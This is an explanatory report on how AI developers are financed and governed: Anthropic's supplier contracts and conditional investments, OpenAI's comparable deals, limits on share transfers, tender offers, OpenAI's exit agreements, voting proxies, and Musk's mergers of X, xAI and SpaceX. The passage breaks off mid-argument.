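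*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't need the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. It can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which develops the rival Grok models, are easier to leave. They could bring SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. But the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave on 90 days' notice.

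Anthropic's commitments of all kinds totalled $895.4 billion in its amended filing of November 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Of this, $213.8 billion could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance for a data centre. Nearly all of that $213.8 billion would be spent after September 2027.

### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's conditions

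Fortune reported that $30 billion of the $40 billion Google promised Anthropic in April 2026 depended on milestones. By October, only $20 billion of that $30 billion remained. Anthropic's May funding round probably explains the difference. Anthropic (2026) announced that the round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Amazon provided $5 billion of this, and the other $10 billion may have come from Google.

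Anthropic can ask for Google's remaining money until December 2030. To get it, Anthropic must meet targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months and conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies. Google can defer the money tied to the revenue targets. Zinner found that Anthropic had drawn none of it by 30 June and had historically exceeded the targets.

Such a condition makes Google's money least dependable when sales are weak, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to need it. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for safety testing and missed a target as a result, it could lose Google's funding for a time as well as the sales. Because the targets are secret, outsiders cannot tell how long a delay Anthropic could afford.

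Amazon's condition concerns capacity. In April 2026 it invested $5 billion and said it might add up to $20 billion, at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money. Other investors had by then offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At the lower valuation, $5 billion bought about 1.4% of Anthropic. At $800 billion it would have bought about 0.6%. Anthropic may have accepted the lower price partly to secure chips, since it had also signed an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity. (Developers measure large data centres by the electrical power they use.)

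By October, up to $15 billion of Amazon's commitment remained, which is consistent with the $5 billion it provided in May. Anthropic can draw this money in $5 billion installments as it reaches capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic can therefore work toward Google's test by selling more to any customer, but toward Amazon's only by expanding its use of Amazon's equipment.

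Amazon and Google can each waive the limit on their own stake in Anthropic, which may explain how Amazon exceeded its 12% cap after the listing. Any money that a limit prevents from converting into shares remains an interest-free loan.

Amazon also held $6.2 billion of older interest-free notes in October. When they fall due, Amazon can take repayment by "set-off", which means deducting the debt from certain bills it owes Anthropic. If those bills came to $2 billion, for example, Amazon could keep that money and collect the other $4.2 billion in cash. If Anthropic ran out of money, set-off would spare Amazon from waiting with other creditors for the $2 billion.

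However, Amazon has little reason to want repayment while Anthropic is doing well. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the notes Amazon holds convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, which were worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price of $83.

AMD, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips. Forkast, a news site, put the planned capacity of the chips at two gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors found in the amended filing that AMD's commitment also depends on "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". So even if the chips arrive on time, a disagreement about price or financing could delay the investment.

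### What the November share sale changed

When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Part of this money was not new, because purchases by Google and AMD counted towards what they had already promised (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Google paid about $10 billion, which cut its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD paid $2.5 billion and has up to $2.5 billion left to provide. If AMD's contract released $1 billion at each of five stages, for instance, Anthropic would get nothing more at the first two stages and $500 million at the third.

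| Supplier | Promise in 2026 | Provided before the listing | Provided at the listing | Still available | Main condition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Google | $40 billion | $20 billion, probably | $10 billion | $10 billion | Anthropic's revenue |
| Amazon | $25 billion | $10 billion | None | $15 billion | Capacity milestones |
| AMD | $5 billion | None | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Delivery and installation of chips |
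| Broadcom | $42 billion of notes | None expected | None of the notes | $42 billion | Payment of chip rent only |

Broadcom's purchase of about $1 billion of shares was separate from its notes, so the table leaves it out.

The sale weakened the suppliers' leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic received $12.5 billion without having to meet the conditions for drawing that money later, and Google and AMD gave up the chance to delay the money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales together, far more than Google's last $10 billion.

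### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Broadcom turns Google's designs for its AI chips, called TPUs, into working chips and leases TPU equipment to Anthropic. An Anthropic subsidiary will owe Broadcom quarterly fees. Rijo found that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of these fees, and that the contract forbids the subsidiary to pay any of that sum in cash.

Broadcom could lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. The lease costs an average of $6.3 billion a quarter, so the full amount would pay for roughly 20 months. The loan would take the form of notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can name another company to provide the financing.

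Notes issued in normal conditions carry interest of 9% a year. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so it later owes interest on the interest. For notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period, the rate is 13%. The debt after a number of quarters is:

debt = sum borrowed × (1 + annual rate ÷ 4)^number of quarters

| Time since a $10 billion note | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
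|---|---:|---:|
| 1 year | $10.9 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 2 years | $11.9 billion | $12.9 billion |
| 3 years | $13.1 billion | $14.7 billion |

After three years the higher rate has added about $1.6 billion to the debt. If the notes convert at a fixed price, Broadcom would also get more shares because of the added interest.

Anthropic warned investors that it could default on the lease by missing payments or failing to perform other duties. Certain defaults could make a large part of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's ability to pay with notes. If half of the $125.2 billion fell due, Anthropic would owe about $63 billion, ten times the average quarterly rent. In April 2026, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account as security for Broadcom, and it may have to add more.

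A Breach Period probably begins with a default of this kind. If so, the notes would cost more, and might not be available at all, when Anthropic was short of cash. They are more useful for postponing rent while the company grows as planned than for surviving a crisis.

Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before it listed, and its cash from the November sales makes it less likely to need them. The notes are also fairly expensive. Among the outside investors who financed an earlier chip lease for Anthropic, those without a guarantee from Broadcom accepted 8.5%.

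### What Broadcom can do if Anthropic defaults

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the earlier lease, for which a company was set up to borrow $34.5 billion, buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, so it would have to cover up to that amount if the company defaulted.

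The guarantee made the debt cheaper. Most of the guaranteed lenders accepted 5.75%, compared with 8.5% for those without a guarantee. The guaranteed lenders are also first in line for repayment, which explains part of the difference.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange the sale of the equipment. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the guaranteed lenders were owed $20 billion and the other lenders $4 billion, and the equipment then sold for $14 billion. The guaranteed lenders would get all $14 billion from the sale and $6 billion from Broadcom, while the other lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's total liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

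These rights would give Broadcom control of the chips, but no vote on how Anthropic runs its business. The threat of losing the chips could still be serious, since Anthropic needs computing power to serve customers and train new models. But if Broadcom took control of them, it would have to find another tenant or sell specialised equipment, perhaps while many other companies were cutting back.

Google has a similar role in some of the data centres that will house the chips. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five sites, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and make available to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent at one of them, Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, which could make it Anthropic's landlord there as well as its shareholder and the designer of the chips.

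These guarantees have grown quickly. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a further $63 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom says in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) that it will support the equipment's value by an amount equal to the senior portion of the debt.

### How OpenAI's deals compare

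OpenAI has used a wider range of designs than Anthropic, and some of its largest announcements were less binding than they sounded.

| Supplier | OpenAI's purchases | What the supplier offered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A further $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 | $13 billion, promised between 2019 and 2023 | None known that tie the investment to this purchase |
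| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems, planned in September 2025 | Up to $100 billion, later replaced by $30 billion | The original money depended on each gigawatt installed |
| AMD | Six gigawatts of chips | A warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Installation, AMD's share price and OpenAI's own milestones |
| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud services, later increased by $100 billion | $50 billion | $35 billion depends on a listing or a technological milestone |

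Microsoft negotiated OpenAI's promise to buy more from it, a $250 billion purchase, years after it first invested. At the same time, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which made OpenAI freer to buy from others.

Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The letter did not oblige Nvidia to invest, and the companies never completed the deal. Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round, reportedly without any installation milestones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

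*Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (trend, 2026) relayed media reports that Nvidia was negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI. If Nvidia gave the guarantee and OpenAI failed to pay, Nvidia could owe far more than it had invested.

In October 2025, AMD offered OpenAI a warrant to buy AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI gains the right to buy them in stages, as it installs between one and six gigawatts of chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. If OpenAI met every condition and AMD's shares stood at $600, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

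In its deal with Anthropic, AMD pays for shares in its customer, the reverse of its deal with OpenAI. Both deals reward the installation of chips, but a fall in AMD's share price would reduce the value of the deal to OpenAI and not to Anthropic. Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, has also issued a warrant. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that this warrant takes effect on payment, which protects Akamai better than if it took effect when orders were placed.

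Amazon at first sold OpenAI cloud services without investing in it. In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI increased its cloud purchases by $100 billion. The last $35 billion of the investment depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so it may have to wait longer for that money unless it reaches the milestone first. The condition gives OpenAI an incentive to list its shares whether or not its leaders think the time is right.

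### The argument over circular financing

Critics call these deals circular because some of a supplier's investment returns to it as revenue. Investors may mistake purchases the supplier financed for independent demand. In a November 2026 speech, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr named circular financing among the possible risks to financial stability, according to *Meet Your Overlords* (Roach, 2026). Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue.

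At Anthropic, suppliers' money covers a minority of the spending. The $40 billion Google has promised is 35% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with it, and Amazon's $25 billion is 23%. Customers' payments matter more. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which exceeded the $9.86 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million.

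The commitments look riskier when future bills are considered. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over that period, slightly less than those bills alone. Anthropic orders capacity early because it expects to grow, and it has plenty of cash to cover a shortfall for a year or two. Over ten years, though, its suppliers are relying on growth that isn't guaranteed.

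The suppliers' own accounts are a weaker guide to how well the investments are performing. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, most of it presumably unrealized. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes later in the year differed by $15.7 billion. It also compared the two sides' public filings and identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in only four. Investors would therefore struggle to trace how much of one company's revenue began as another company's investment.

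Circular financing is not necessarily a sign of weak demand. A chip supplier may know more than a bank about how a developer uses the chips, so it may be better able to judge the risk. But the supplier also profits from the sale, so it may finance a customer that a lender with no product to sell would refuse.

### How much power the suppliers have gained

A supplier can put pressure on a developer by withholding money, enforcing a default or refusing to provide more capacity. The strength of each threat depends on the developer's alternatives. Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and manages the chips as a single pool, which makes it easier to use competition between suppliers to its advantage.

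However, these suppliers are not fully independent of one another. Broadcom's equipment leases, which Rijo put at $161.2 billion, involve chips that Google designed. Those leases and the Google cloud contract total about $276 billion, or 31% of Anthropic's commitments. The minimum payments also make leaving any of the large cloud companies expensive.

Smaller suppliers may not be much of an alternative to the largest cloud companies. The technology analyst Nick Patience noted that Anthropic could terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda after Lambda missed a deadline for a data-centre lease. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another company, Nscale, depended on financing it had not yet found. Patience thought that Anthropic protected itself by spreading its business among suppliers, but that the largest cloud companies still had considerable say over its costs.

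Suppliers depend on Anthropic as well. Its orders may provide around a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, trend reported. Broadcom also works on chips with OpenAI, in a programme that Tom's Hardware put at 10 gigawatts, so two customers account for much of its expected growth. Broadcom would probably renegotiate before enforcing a default against Anthropic, because enforcement could reduce its sales, trigger its guarantees and lower the value of its shares in Anthropic. Amazon, with a far larger stake, would have even more to lose.

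SpaceX has fewer such reasons to be patient. It competes with Anthropic, and its contracts allow it to withdraw a large amount of capacity on 90 days' notice from 2027. But one unnamed customer, identified in press reports as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Withdrawing the capacity would hurt SpaceX too unless it could quickly rent the chips to somebody else.

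There is much less evidence that suppliers have used their rights against Anthropic than that the rights exist. Zinner makes this distinction, and the published contracts don't show any supplier demanding a change to Anthropic's models, leaders or safety policy. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's several roles created "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power, but a company has to disclose serious risks before it lists, so the warning does not mean a conflict had occurred. The British regulator's finding that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI is stronger evidence of supplier influence because it drew on internal documents, but it concerned a period when OpenAI had one main supplier.

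Anthropic had the stronger position in the best-documented dispute over its financing. Semafor reported that the company resisted showing detailed accounts to lenders considering the part of the chip debt that Broadcom did not guarantee. Such disclosure is normal in lending, and some lenders refused to take part. The deal still raised the full $34.5 billion.

Anthropic may also have been first to use the exit terms in its contracts with SpaceX. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic was returning chips in late November 2026 while SpaceX cut its rents. The contracts did not yet allow cancellation, so SpaceX may have agreed to an early return, or Anthropic may have told SpaceX in advance that it would leave.

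## Secondary sales and limits on transfer

To exit a private AI developer, a shareholder has to make a secondary sale, meaning a sale of existing shares to another holder, and almost always needs the company's permission. The company gets no money from the sale, but the sale matters to it because the buyer may gain votes or a right to see the accounts.

### Consent and the right to buy first

Anthropic's bylaws require the board to approve any transfer of preferred or common stock. Anthropic (2026) warns that a sale without approval is void and that it will not record the buyer as a stockholder. The buyer would then have no vote or claim on the company. OpenAI (2025) also requires its written consent for transfers, including indirect transfers and pledges of shares as loan collateral.

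Delaware law permits these restrictions if the company gives notice of them or the buyer knows about them. A new restriction binds shares already issued only if their holder agrees to it or votes for it. If a company tightens its rules after its first few rounds, early investors may be freer to sell than later ones.

Many companies also have a right of first refusal, which lets them match an outsider's offer. Suppose an employee agrees to sell 1,000 shares to a hedge fund at $200 each. The company can buy them for the same $200,000, and it can often pass that right to an existing investor. If either one buys the shares, the employee gets the same money, but the fund has spent time on a deal it cannot complete. Outsiders who expect this may offer less or not bid at all.

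Companies have ordinary reasons for these controls. They may want to keep shares away from competitors or limit the number of shareholders. American law requires a private company to publish regular accounts once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or expertise. Employees who received their shares as pay are not counted.

### Special-purpose vehicles and void sales

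Many people who want shares in these companies cannot buy them directly, so they buy into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership set up for one investment. OnlyCFO, a finance newsletter, says that an SPV pools many people's money and appears among a company's shareholders as a single holder. The SPV's manager casts any votes. Its investors own part of the SPV rather than shares in the developer, and they generally have no right to see the developer's accounts.

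Some SPVs buy into other SPVs, and each may charge a fee. If someone invests $100,000 through three layers that each take 5% at the start, about $85,700 is left to buy shares. The shares must rise almost 17% before the investor breaks even, and more if the managers also take part of the profit.

Other sellers offer forward contracts, in which a shareholder promises to deliver shares later, usually after a listing. Some sell digital tokens whose price follows the shares. OpenAI's warning covers both. It came two weeks after the company disowned "OpenAI tokens" that the brokerage Robinhood was giving to European customers. Anthropic is stricter about SPVs and bans them from holding its stock.

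In May 2026 Anthropic named eight trading platforms as unauthorised, including the well-known firms Hiive and Forge. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) pointed out that many people, and perhaps institutions, might think they owned Anthropic shares when they did not. Forge and Hiive replied that they completed transfers only with the company's approval, according to Quartz (2026). Another firm, Sydecar, said it did administrative work and left the organisers of each deal to confirm that they had consent. By August, Anthropic's list named only Unicorns Exchange, which calls itself a matchmaking service. Anthropic says removing a firm from the list does not mean it approves of the firm's deals.

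If a sale is void, the original holder still owns the shares and may also have the buyer's money, so the buyer has to sue. OpenAI warns that the shares themselves may become invalid, which would hurt the seller too. *Holifield v. XRI* (2023) suggests that Delaware courts take such wording seriously. A limited liability company's agreement declared forbidden transfers void, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that this wording prevented the holder from saving a transfer by arguing that the company had gone along with it. The case is a less certain guide to corporations. Anthropic is a corporation, and OpenAI's business, which was still a limited liability company when it published its warning in July 2025, has since become one.

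### How OpenAI's 2025 tender offer worked

Most staff can sell a meaningful amount only when the company organises a tender offer. OpenAI's autumn 2025 sale is among the best documented.

Before employees could sell, OpenAI arranged a price with a group of buyers that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the SoftBank-led round earlier in 2025. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, named the buyers as SoftBank, Thrive Capital, the investment firm Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price. Employees could sell at that price or keep their holdings, but they could not auction them.

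OpenAI also set the size of its employee share sale. It planned a sale of about $6 billion and then raised the limit to $10.3 billion, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. Current and former employees could sell if they had held their stakes for at least two years, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Investors could not sell their stakes through it.

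American securities rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. For listed shares, the buyer must also open the offer to every holder of the class on the same terms. That second requirement does not cover private companies, so OpenAI could lawfully exclude some holders.

OpenAI approached its staff in early September, and they had until the end of the month to decide. If staff had offered more shares than the limit allowed, the buyers would normally have cut each person's sale in proportion. With $12 billion on offer, for instance, someone who wanted to sell $1 million would have sold about $860,000. Staff actually sold $6.6 billion, or 64% of the limit, and the deal closed in October.

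The buyers gained little formal power. OpenAI had no ordinary shares yet, so employees sold units that gave holders part of its profits but no vote for its board. When OpenAI restructured later that month, its owners' stakes became shares in OpenAI Group, whose board the Foundation appoints. Buyers of employees' holdings usually receive neither information rights, which employees seldom have, nor the payment priority of preferred stock. SoftBank and Thrive already had their own contracts with OpenAI, but the extra units might have helped a smaller investor qualify for regular financial accounts.

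### Prices and buyers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic made its first offer to buy shares from staff in the spring of 2025. The Information reported that it offered to buy up to 20% of the equity of current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning another sale for some employees at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

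Investors put the same value on Anthropic, before adding their own money, in the $30 billion round led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026), and the investment firm Coatue. Three months later, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion before the new money, or $965 billion including it.

| Tender offer | Terms | Valuation | Share price at the next funding round, compared with the tender |
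|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Up to $2 million a person | $61.5 billion | About 2.8 times |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion sold, $10.3 billion allowed | $500 billion | About 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, planned in February 2026 | Some employees eligible | At least $350 billion before new money | About 2.4 times |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion sold | $852 billion | About 1.4 times |

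The last column is a rough estimate because it subtracts each round's new money from the valuation but ignores other shares issued between the two dates. Staff who sold missed large gains, though they could not have foreseen them, and many had most of their wealth in one company.

In August 2026 OpenAI bought back employees' shares instead of inviting outside investors to buy them, according to Yicai's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026). An investor who buys employees' shares acquires the votes attached to them, whereas a buyback eliminates those votes and slightly increases every remaining holder's percentage of the company. OpenAI bought back about 0.8% of the company, so a holder with 10% would have ended up with about 10.08%.

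A buyback also spends money that the company could use for computing power. Standard protective provisions would let preferred holders veto a buyback of this size, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's investors could.

### OpenAI's exit papers

A company that decides who may sell its shares can use that power against people who have already earned theirs. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had earned the right to keep after leaving.

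OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel a former employee's units and to exclude the person from tender offers. According to Vox, when one former employee hired a lawyer and resisted a threat to cancel their units, OpenAI warned that the person might not be able to take part in future sales. The person would have kept the units but, with no public listing expected soon, might have had no way to sell them.

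Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign the papers. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose it. The papers meant that some of the people best able to judge OpenAI's safety work could lose money if they criticized the company publicly.

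Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained similar powers. The signature weakens his claim that he did not know, though it does not prove that he had read or understood every clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units, and it released most of those employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

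In June 2024 OpenAI changed its rules on tender offers, saying that current and former employees would have the same limit and could sell at the same time. CNBC had reported that in some earlier sales former employees could sell at most $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. The October 2025 sale included former staff.

Publicity seems to have forced OpenAI to make the change. Kokotajlo and his former colleagues held equity without voting rights, and no investor is known to have objected. OpenAI's statements did not give staff a right to a tender offer, so staff still depend on the company to hold one.

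### The votes of shares given to charity

Anthropic has used contracts to keep voting control of some shares after they changed hands. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among Anthropic's October 2026 exhibits. They let Dario Amodei vote shares held by two charities.

A proxy is permission to cast someone else's votes, and a shareholder can normally withdraw it at any time. Under Delaware law, a proxy can be irrevocable only while its holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), the Court of Chancery decided that a chief executive's interest in his position was enough. Amodei would probably meet that test while he runs Anthropic, but he might not if he left.

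The charities presumably keep the economic value of their shares, but they cannot vote against management, even if they come to believe that Anthropic is harming the causes they support. A charity might accept this because it received the shares as a gift. Anthropic's board also had to approve transfers of the company's private stock, so it could have required a proxy as a condition of approval, although no public evidence shows that it did.

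The arrangement could cover more shares as employees donate more. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches their donations up to three to one. If an employee gave 100 shares to one of the two charities and Anthropic added 300 new ones, Amodei would gain the votes of 400 shares, including 100 that the employee could previously have voted independently.

Founders of other companies have gained far more power through proxies. Before Facebook listed in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 57% of its votes, roughly half of them through proxies from other shareholders. At Anthropic, Amodei alone holds the proxies for the charities' votes. The founders together now hold 50.1% of the general vote by other means, so the charities' votes would matter mainly if holders of ordinary voting shares had to approve something separately.

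### Whether the option to sell restrains leaders

In theory, shareholders can put pressure on the leaders of a private company by selling their shares, as they can at a listed company. If the sales lower the share price, the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and staff paid in shares may look for other jobs.

Tender offers exert little of this pressure, because the company negotiates the price before anyone decides whether to sell. The amount left unsold provides some information, but it is hard to interpret. A person familiar with OpenAI's 2025 sale told Ghaffary that the shortfall could reflect confidence in the business. Employees might equally have held back because of taxes or because they expected a better price within months. Nor do sales necessarily show dissatisfaction with management, since employees may have sold to buy a house.

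Trading that the company does not organise can give a more independent price. In the spring of 2026, prices on Forge implied a value above $1 trillion for Anthropic, while investors were offering to fund it at $850 billion to $900 billion, according to Glitchwire, a minor news site that drew on Business Insider and TechCrunch. Anthropic's May round, at $965 billion, fell between the two. But few shares trade on such markets, and some buyers pay extra because they cannot get into a funding round. Anthropic's warnings probably made the market even smaller. OpenAI's difficulty in raising money at $1.4 trillion that September was a clearer signal, because the company itself needed the money.

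The evidence is stronger that leaders can use transfers to choose their shareholders. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had paid about $500 million for non-voting Anthropic shares, put them up for sale in 2024. CNBC reported that Anthropic's founders had the right to object to buyers and that the company had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest part for about $500 million. Anthropic had a public-spirited reason for ruling out Saudi Arabia, but its founders could use the same right to exclude an investor that planned to challenge management.

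OpenAI's leaders have also used a sale by staff to bring in a friendly investor. In late 2024 SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.5 billion of employees' holdings, according to CNBC, and a few months later it led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round. The sale gave SoftBank a larger stake, gave employees cash, and strengthened OpenAI's relationship with a future funder. Existing investors had no obvious reason to object, since the sale did not dilute them.

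*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes another drawback of letting unhappy people leave an organisation. The members who care most about its faults are often the first to go, and those who remain are less likely to complain. At OpenAI, removing a director takes two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation. Suppose critics hold 70% of those votes, and one of them sells shares carrying 5% of the votes to a supporter of the board. The critics then hold 65%, which is too few to remove a director. OpenAI can reject a buyer who would join the critics and approve one who would not.

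Hirschman's argument applies less well to holders without votes, who can do little if they stay. New buyers may also watch a company more closely than the employees who sold them the shares. A fund that has paid $1 billion can afford lawyers and analysts, and it can question managers without the risk of being fired that an employee would face.

Employees have some power to obtain liquidity. OpenAI's 2025 sale came while Meta was offering researchers nine-figure pay packages, and Ghaffary suggested that cash from a sale could persuade staff to stay. A company that never let employees sell would lose people. Staff can also threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's did in November 2023. Investors have no comparable threat once they have paid, and both companies designed their largest tender offers for staff. An investor unhappy with the company therefore had to find its own buyer and ask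 the company to consent to the sale.

Anthropic's listing gave strategic investors such as Amazon and Google the option of selling their non-voting shares to buyers who can vote them. According to the company's registration statement, the shares generally convert to voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a fund that bought them could vote against Anthropic's leaders.

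## Elon Musk's mergers of X, xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk held a majority of the votes in xAI, the social network X (formerly Twitter) and SpaceX, and he combined all three in less than a year. In each merger he controlled both the buyer and the seller, so outside investors depended on him to set a price fair to both companies' shareholders.

### xAI's legal form and its votes

Musk founded xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to state records in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). It began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, committed to having a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. CNBC later reported, citing state records, that xAI had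 dropped this status by 9 May 2024. xAI completed a $6 billion funding round later that month, so the investors in that round bought into a company that was no longer a benefit corporation.

Those investors received far fewer votes than the first investors. Each share of series A preferred stock cost $1 and carried ten votes, while each share of the later series cost between $11.97 and $75.46 and carried one vote, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By the end of 2025, series A holders had provided about 2% of the money xAI had raised from preferred stock but held about 86% of the preferred votes.

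xAI's charter also let holders of a set percentage of the preferred votes convert all the preferred stock into common stock. Series A holders could meet any threshold up to 86% by themselves, and so take away the later investors' priority in payment. They would also have controlled any protective provision that counted all the preferred votes together. It is unclear whether any later investor had a veto of its own.

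By the time SpaceX bought xAI, no investor had a seat on xAI's board. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract for the purchase, refers to xAI's "sole director". The registration statement lists Musk as a director of xAI before the merger, so he was evidently the only one.

### Four deals and their prices

| Date | Deal | Price | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|---|
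| March 2025 | xAI acquires X for shares | X $33 billion, xAI $80 billion | Majority of votes in both |
| July 2025 | SpaceX commits $2 billion to xAI | $36.56 a share | Majority of votes in both |
| January 2026 | Tesla invests $2 billion in xAI | $75.46 a share | Majority of votes in xAI; chief executive of Tesla and owner of about 20% |
| February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI for shares | xAI $250 billion, SpaceX $1 trillion | Majority of votes in both |

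Musk announced the first merger, between X and xAI, in a post on X on 28 March 2025, according to the valuation firm Mercer Capital. A new holding company took over both businesses. Each xAI share became one share of the new company, and each X share became 2.776 shares. X's shares had a reported value of $33 billion, after subtracting about $12 billion of debt. Including the debt, the deal valued X at $45 billion, slightly more than the $44 billion Musk paid for Twitter in 2022.

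Funding rounds provide some outside evidence for these values. *All in the Family* (Davis, 2026) lists a round in which X raised $1 billion the same month at a valuation of $32 billion, and puts xAI's value at $60 billion in its previous round, in December 2024. If the merger had used those valuations, X's holders would have received 35% of the combined company. They received 29%, so by this measure the terms favoured xAI's holders.

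But X's round was small, and other estimates of its value were much lower. In August 2024 the asset manager Fidelity valued its stake in X at a price that implied the whole company was worth about $9.4 billion, TechCrunch reported. X also owned 250 million series A shares of xAI, worth about $5.4 billion at the December price, so xAI's holders were partly paying for a stake in their own company.

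The second merger valued xAI at $75.46 a share, the price investors had paid in January. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, which implies a price of about $527 per SpaceX share. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes the valuations of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI to people familiar with the deal. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX's shares had last sold in December at a valuation of $800 billion. At that valuation, xAI's shareholders would have received about 24% of the combined company instead of 20%.

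### What a wrong price costs

In a merger paid for in shares, the split between the two groups of holders matters more than the headline values. If Musk had valued X at $330 billion and xAI at $800 billion, X's holders would still have received 29%. They gain at the expense of xAI's holders only if X's share of the reported total is higher than its share of the true total:

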